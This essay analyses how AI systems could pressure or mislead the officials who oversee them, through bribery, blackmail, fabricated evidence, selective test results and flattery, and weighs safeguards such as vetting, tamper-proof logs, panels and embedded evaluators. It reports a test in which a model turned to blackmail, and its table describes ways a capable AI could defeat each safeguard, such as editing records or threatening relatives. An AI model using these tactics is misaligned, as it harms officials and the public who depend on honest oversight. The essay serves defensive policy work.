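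Agencies can also vet staff in "public trust" positions that don't involve national security. OPM's *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* says agencies had to enrol all these employees in continuous vetting by the end of September 2025. By mid-2026, they had enrolled only 54%, according to the Performance Accountability Council's figures.

The main drawback of vetting is delay. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites a finding that the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average in early 2025, against a goal of 114. Processing times have fallen since then, but a new AI agency may still lose good engineers to companies that can hire them in three weeks. If the agency lets people start before their checks are complete, it has to make sure the checks happen. The same article describes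 a report that one White House aide worked for more than a year without completing the normal process.

### What officials tell chatbots

An official fills in a vetting questionnaire every few years, but she may talk to a chatbot every day. She might ask it about a lump in her breast, a letter from a debt collector or how to end an affair. In the hospital example, suppose the official once asked a chatbot whether she really had to declare her shares. The company that runs the chatbot may now have a dated record showing that she knew about the rule.

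Deleting a chatbot conversation may not remove the risk of blackmail. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. Users had no say in the order, which has since ended.

Email providers and search engines have held private information for decades, but chatbot records differ in two ways. People explain themselves to a chatbot in full sentences, so the record may contain motives and doubts as well as facts. The company that stores an official's conversations may also be the applicant whose models she reviews. If she uses its chatbot for private matters, she gives the company information that she might not have told her own security office.

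There is no good evidence that any developer or AI system has used private chats to pressure an official. The hospital system's threat and the blackmail in Anthropic's test were both based on email. But a system with access to an official's chat history might not need to search thousands of messages for a weakness, because she may have described it herself.

The reporting rules took effect in 2017, before today's chatbots existed, and don't mention chatbots. An agency could give its officials a separate chatbot for work, under a contract that bars the developer from keeping or reading what they write. The rule against using an applicant's system privately during a decision would also help, but would be hard to enforce, and investigating compliance would mean collecting more private information.

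### False evidence and threats to relatives

Vetting protects an official by finding out what she has to hide. An official with nothing to hide has nothing to disclose in advance, but the AI system could still threaten to release a fabricated video of her taking a bribe. Her decision then depends on whether she expects her agency to believe her. Suppose the harm to her would be 10 if the agency believed the video. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that it would, the expected value of refusing is −7 and she approves. If she thinks the chance is 30%, the expected value is −3 and she refuses. A competent and fair investigation protects her in this case, rather than a background check.

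The Security Executive Agent's guidelines count it in an official's favour if damaging information about her is unsubstantiated or comes from an unreliable source. But they also resolve doubt against her, and direct adjudicators to consider whether to suspend her clearance while they investigate. An AI system could exploit this without threatening anybody. It could send an anonymous report about a strict official a week before her decision, and if the agency suspended her, a more accommodating colleague might take over the case. She could be cleared two months later, after her colleague had granted the approval. An agency should therefore check whether an accusation arrived just before an important decision, and postpone the decision if it has to suspend the person making it.

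The vetting process is also starting to use AI. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that an official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency described using it for "little tiny decisions" that then go up to a human. This could make checks faster and more consistent. But it would be unwise to let a model help decide whether officials look suspicious if they oversee that model or its developer.

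Threats to relatives are even harder to guard against through vetting. The guidelines treat a relative abroad as a possible weakness, so an adjudicator may refuse a clearance to someone whose brother lives under a hostile government. That protects the government but not the brother, and it excludes many loyal people because of where their families live. It also doesn't address threats to relatives at home, such as an official's children at a local school. Nearly everyone has someone they would protect, so an agency cannot solve this problem through selective hiring.

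Confession has little effect on such a threat. If the official gives avoiding harm to her brother a weight of 7, that weight is still 7 after she has told her agency everything. Reporting the threat helps only if the agency can protect him or make the threat pointless. The agency could make it pointless by automatically passing the case to other officials, whose names it keeps secret, whenever someone reports a threat. Hurting the brother would then gain the system nothing on that request, though the system might still hurt him to frighten the next official. An applicant could also use this rule to remove a strict official by threatening her, so the agency would need to give the case to someone at least as strict.

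## Which safeguards meet which kind of influence

Passing a case to another official can defeat a threat against the first one, but it doesn't help against a misleading safety test, because the new official reads the same results. The table pairs each kind of influence with the safeguard that suits it best. The last column describes how an AI system far more capable than the official could get around that safeguard.

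| Lever | What changes in the official | Does she know the decision is wrong? | What trace remains | Main safeguard | How it fails against a very capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful argument | Her estimate, for good reasons | The decision is usually right | The argument and its evidence | Time and staff to check claims | It gives more reasons than anyone can check, so she takes them on trust |
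| Selective truth | Her estimate, which full evidence would not support | No | Only true statements | Tests that the oversight body designs | Only the AI understands the software well enough to design them |
| Deception | Her estimate, through a false belief | No | Facts that contradict what she believes, if anyone recorded them | Independent tests and records | It recognises the tests or edits the records |
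| Flattery | Her trust in the system | Usually not | Friendly messages, perhaps none in the application | A second opinion from someone who has never dealt with the system | Its agreement looks like good judgement, and it wins over the second person too |
| Bribery | Her private stake | Usually | The benefit, and the person who took it | Gift, conflict and disclosure rules | The benefit comes from someone with no visible link to the request |
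| Blackmail | Her private stake | Usually | The threat, and the person who received it | A safe way to confess and report | It threatens a relative, whom confession cannot protect |

Truthful argument is in the table because an oversight body has to keep it possible while guarding against the rest.

The safeguards against selective truth and deception fail when the AI system knows more about the software than anyone on the official's side. Those against bribery and blackmail fail when the system can reach people outside the agency's view, such as a supplier or an official's brother. A developer can reduce the second problem by denying its system money, contacts and access to private mail, but it can hardly deny the system knowledge of the software it maintains.

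### Who notices

A bribe or a threat works only if the official understands it, so every attempt creates a witness. Suppose an AI system tries to bribe 30 officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). The 10% figure may be optimistic, since Bengio and colleagues note that victims of AI-driven fraud often hesitate to report it, out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. But if each official had only a 2% chance of reporting the offer, the chance of at least one report would still be 45%.

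Now suppose the system misleads the same 30 officials by selecting test results that make it look good. None of them has anything to report. Someone could still discover the problem by running the right test, but if all 30 rely on the developer's results, quite possibly nobody will.

Better records could partly make up for the missing witness. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, a 2026 training framework, recommends that organisations log conversations in which manipulation is a risk and define in advance what separates legitimate influence from manipulation. Logs should work quite well against flattery. If a system agreed with 95% of the opinions of the official who decides its requests, but only 60% of her colleagues' opinions on similar questions, an auditor would have good reason to investigate.

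The framework also recommends collecting complaints about perceived manipulation. This will help people who feel pressured, but someone who believes a false report won't know to complain.

A log of conversations also can't expose selective truth on its own, because it contains what the system told the official but not what it left out. The auditor would also need a record of the tests the system ran and the files it read. In *Secure human oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) warn about who can edit such records. Several of them work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and they treat the people who oversee an AI system as part of an IT system that someone might attack. Neither the overseers nor the AI system should be able to alter the logs, because a bribed overseer could use that access to hide what she did, and so could the AI system.

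### Who can be punished

Penalties require an offender to punish, but when an AI system acts on its own initiative, criminal law may not apply to the system or its developer. This matters least for bribery, because courts can still punish the official who takes the money.

An official deceived by an AI has done nothing wrong, so the only party worth deterring is the AI, which the law has trouble reaching. Selective truth and flattery are often not offences at all.

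Low detection rates make it harder to deter violations with fines. If a developer gains $10 million from an unsound approval and the authorities discover only one such case in 50, a fine has to exceed $500 million to remove the expected gain. Few courts would impose a fine that large on a company for testing its software on too many new machines.

An agency can instead take away what the applicant gained, by making every approval lapse automatically if a test on the agency's list turns out to be missing. Nobody would have to prove intent, and the rule would apply equally whether a person or an AI system prepared the application. This is probably the most useful deterrent against selective truth. It fails when the effects of the approval can't be undone, for example if the developer has published a model that anyone can copy.

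Retraining comes closest to a penalty on the system itself, but Bengio and colleagues warn that training models to give true answers can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect. If a developer retrained its system after every reported threat, reports would fall to zero whether the system had stopped making threats or had begun influencing people in ways they don't notice.

### Adding officials

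Requiring more officials is a good defence against blackmail, because one official's secret gives no hold over another. Suppose one official in five has a secret that would make her give in to blackmail. An AI system that needs one particular official then has a 20% chance of being able to blackmail her. If it needs all three members of a panel, the chance falls to 0.8% (0.2³). If it needs only two of the three, the chance is about 10%, so the voting rule matters as much as the number of members.

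Adding members to a committee helps much less when they rely on the same source, for example if three officials all read the same unrepresentative test results. A committee can also be surprisingly cheap to bribe if the briber's promises are credible.

The LessWrong post *Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive* assumes that adding an official who never meets the AI system would help. In its model, the system may persuade Alice, but Alice can't then use the same method on Bob unless she already had that skill. This seems plausible for charm, because Bob hasn't had months of pleasant conversation with the system, and Alice's fondness for it gives him little reason to be persuaded.

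It is much less plausible for evidence. If the system gives Alice ten favourable results and leaves out ten unfavourable ones, she can pass the favourable ones to Bob without any special talent. The post makes an exception for information that Alice feels compelled to share widely. If Alice works in an oversight body, sharing what she learns is her job, so the exception would cover a large part of what she does.

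Another post on the forum, *Methods of defense against AGI manipulation*, suggests recording each reviewer's findings separately and investigating serious discrepancies. That should expose a reviewer the system has flattered or paid, because her findings will differ from the others'. It won't work if the system has misled all the reviewers, because their findings will agree.

The same post proposes rotating reviewers and auditors every two to three months. At that pace nobody at the agency would ever know the software well, so rotation would probably reduce flattery, a weak influence, while strengthening selective truth, a more serious one.

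An agency that can afford one more post should therefore hire an engineer who runs her own tests rather than a fourth person to read the file.

### Closing one lever at a time

Anyone trying to influence an official will use whichever available method involves the least effort and risk. Suppose that, for an AI system, blackmailing an official would involve 2 units of effort and risk, misleading her with selected evidence 3, and bribing her 8. The agency then introduces excellent protection against blackmail, which raises the figure for blackmail to 20. The system switches to selected evidence, so influencing her now involves 3 units instead of 2.

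There is some evidence that AI models switch in this way, although researchers produced it on purpose. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, lead author on Anthropic's blackmail study, says that if the model planned to email the chief executive, his team added a line to its instructions saying the executive was on a plane and out of reach, "so it finds other options". The model eventually resorted to blackmail.

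The scenario was contrived, but it does show that an AI system can switch to another route of influence when one is closed. This suggests that an oversight body should be careful about which routes it closes. A system with a real chance of appeal, say to a different panel within ten days, has less reason to try something worse.

Whether switching to another kind of influence does harm depends on the request. If the request is sound, a system that can no longer threaten anyone may send better evidence instead. If it is unsound, full and honest evidence will not help, so the system is left with selective truth, deception and flattery. Good protection against bribes and threats would therefore lead systems with the worst requests to use methods that leave no witness. That protection is still worth having, because an agency that made blackmail easy would be blackmailed. But a fall in reported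 threats would not show that officials were making better decisions.

Two levers can also work together when neither would work alone. In the hospital example, the official puts the chance that the request is sound at 0.6, and her sum for approving is −6. Suppose months of flattery raise her estimate to 0.7. Her sum rises to 7 − 9 = −2, and she still refuses. A small favour worth 3 to her, without the flattery, would bring the sum only to −6 + 3 = −3. With both, the sum is −2 + 3 = +1, and she approves.

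Investigators who looked at the favour and the conversations separately would think the favour too small to buy such a decision and the conversations merely courteous. The official might see nothing seriously wrong either, because she thinks the request is probably sound. So an agency with separate ethics and technical review offices should make sure that someone sees both offices' files.

### Are bribes and threats the greater danger?

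Selective truth and flattery seem to be the hardest kinds of influence for oversight to guard against. They leave the official believing she has decided well, they usually break no law, and every statement in the file may be true. The rival view is that an agency should worry mostly about bribery and blackmail, because officials are trained, sceptical people who are hard to persuade, but their mortgages and families make them easy to tempt or frighten.

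The rival view has a strong point about requests that are unlikely to be sound, since a sufficiently frightening threat would get all of them approved. In the prosecutor's example, by contrast, a careful official who knows how the evidence was selected will approve at most a share of requests equal to her initial estimate that a request is sound, divided by the probability she requires for approval. That limit is 80% (0.6/0.75) for the hospital request and 20% (0.15/0.75) for a request with only a 0.15 chance of being sound.

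Blackmail also does clearly more damage than selected evidence when decisions are judged one at a time and the official discounts evidence properly. Among 100 of these poor requests, the selected evidence would lead her to approve 15 sound ones and 5 unsound ones. Each sound approval gains the public 10 and each unsound one loses it 30, so the public would break even. If she approved all 100 under threat, the public would lose an average of 24 per request (0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 30).

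Real officials may not discount misleading evidence enough, since people are often too trusting about what others leave out. It also matters how long the influence lasts. Suppose each approval that a system obtains by threats does the public 24 units of harm and has a 10% chance of coming to light, after which the threats stop. On average there will be ten such approvals, doing 240 units of harm. Suppose each approval based on misleading evidence does 6 units of harm, because the official trusts the evidence too much, but has only a 1% chance of coming to light. On average there will be 100, doing 600 units of harm. If the chance of discovery were 5%, there would be 20, doing 120 units of harm, and the rival view would be right. These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends largely on how often anyone finds out.

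The persuasive effects measured in surveys of the public are modest and fade. Bengio and colleagues expect even smaller effects outside the laboratory, because being wrong has more serious consequences there and people hear competing views. But the same review includes an experiment that seems closer to an official's work. In realistic 30-minute tasks with 40,000-word documents, an AI system that tried to cause errors raised the error rate of 108 participants by 40 percentage points, despite financial incentives of $30. The experiment had no human saboteurs for comparison, and the participants were not inspectors, but it suggests that people with a long file to read and something at stake can be easy to mislead even when their views are hard to change.

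Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that deception influenced AI reviewers most, persuasion less and coercion least. They did not test human reviewers.

The many historical cases of bribed and blackmailed officials, which supporters of the rival view can cite, are a biased sample because bribes and threats leave witnesses. Suppose the known scandals include ten cases of bribery for every case of misleading evidence. If half of all bribery comes to light but only 2% of misleading evidence does, there are actually 50 cases of misleading evidence for every 20 of bribery.

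To make their case, they would need to compare how often officials accept offers or give in to threats with how often the same kind of official is misled about the same kind of decision. They would also need to know how often AI systems make threats in ordinary work, which the contrived tests can't measure. An agency could collect some of this data by counting the offers and threats its staff report each year. It could also send occasional fake offers to staff who have agreed to receive them, to find out what share they report.

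Those who think selective truth is the greater danger need evidence of actual mistakes, and the best source would be an audit of past approvals chosen at random rather than because of a scandal. Suppose auditors reopened 200 approvals, tested each system thoroughly, and found 12 that the agency should have refused. If nine of the 12 came from tests that nobody ran and one from a bribe, that would support their view over the rival one. If the numbers were reversed, an agency should spend its money on vetting. To measure the effect of flattery, researchers would need to give some officials an agreeable AI assistant and others a neutral one for six months, then compare their decisions.

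Until somebody does this, the claim seems right about selective truth but too strong about flattery. A colleague who has never interacted with the system can correct for flattery fairly easily, and the measured effects of flattery on trust are small. Deception should rank second instead, at least where the applicant controls the records. Where officials have no safe way to report a threat, the rival view may well be correct, because the witness exists but stays silent.

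### Protecting the people who oversee AI

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 aim to protect the people who oversee AI in particular. The most prominent concern embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI company with access similar to its employees'. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions include the following:

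- Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
- Companies should admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.
- Companies should not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding.

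The letter addresses many of the kinds of influence in the table. Its rule on rewards deals with bribery, and its protection from retaliation deals with one kind of coercion. Broad access is a strong defence against selective truth, because evaluators who can open the test records do not depend on the results the company chooses to show them. Arvind Narayanan signed the letter even though he doubts that AI will be much better than trained people at persuasion, so people can want these protections without expecting superhuman persuaders.

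The letter has no condition on flattery or on evaluators' personal secrets. Both could matter, because an embedded evaluator may spend months among friendly colleagues and use the company's AI system for her daily work. The company could give her another developer's model for that work, and her employer could have someone outside the building review her conclusions.

The early arrangements fall short of the letter. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. An evaluator at such a firm has a reason to write a mild report even if nobody offers her a bribe. If her firm's other business is worth 20 to her, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it by 35 percentage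 points, a mild report is worth 7 more to her than a harsh one, the same as the bribe that changed the hospital official's decision.

Control over publication is another weak point. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, while it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text. The companies have trade secrets to protect, but a company that can delete passages can turn an evaluator's complete findings into selective truth, and readers would not know what was missing. OpenAI partly addresses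 this by letting evaluators disclose major redactions.

The companies also discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work. This would make it harder to steal secrets, but also harder for a worried engineer to speak freely.

OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not give them the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. These arrangements remain voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, without common rules, the balance of power between companies and evaluators is lopsided.

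Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a developer verify or falsify its safety claims. This is a good way to catch deception, because it compares a specific statement with the facts. It works less well against selective truth, because the evaluator checks only what the developer has claimed. If a developer never claims that its system is safe on old machines, the evaluator has no such claim to test, so she needs the right to add claims of her own. Even then, it is difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings in which evaluators test a model, as Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR.

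A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed private firms to audit how they manage risk. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these auditors. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* also warns that many assessors are small organisations that could easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

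Insurance changes the private stake in a decision, so it defends against something close to bribery. It gives the insurer a reason to look for missing evidence, but no special ability to find it. It also works poorly for the largest risks. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion and a failure would do $50 billion of harm, the insurer bears only 2% of the loss, so it has much less reason to take care than the full harm would justify.

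Ditz and colleagues focus on the overseers. They say that coercion takes away an overseer's control over her actions, bribery corrupts her intentions, and an AI system that schemes against its overseers damages her understanding of the system. They recommend training against bribery, threats and impersonation, a procedure for reporting threats, secure channels for whistleblowers, and clear rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure. These measures suit bribery and blackmail well. An official who has practised responding to threats and knows whom to call is more likely to report one.

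Training is less promising against the kinds of influence that officials don't notice. Bengio and colleagues report limited evidence that education about AI reduces manipulation, and cite research in which people who knew a lot about AI were just as likely as others to be deceived.

Ditz and colleagues also recommend red teaming, in which an independent group attacks an organisation to find its weaknesses. They mainly mean this for IT systems, but an agency could test its own decisions the same way. Its red team could take 20 genuine applications, remove one important test result from each, and send them through the normal review. If the reviewers approved 12 of the 20 without asking for the missing result, the agency would know how exposed it was to selective truth, and the reviewers would learn of their mistakes within weeks instead of after an accident.
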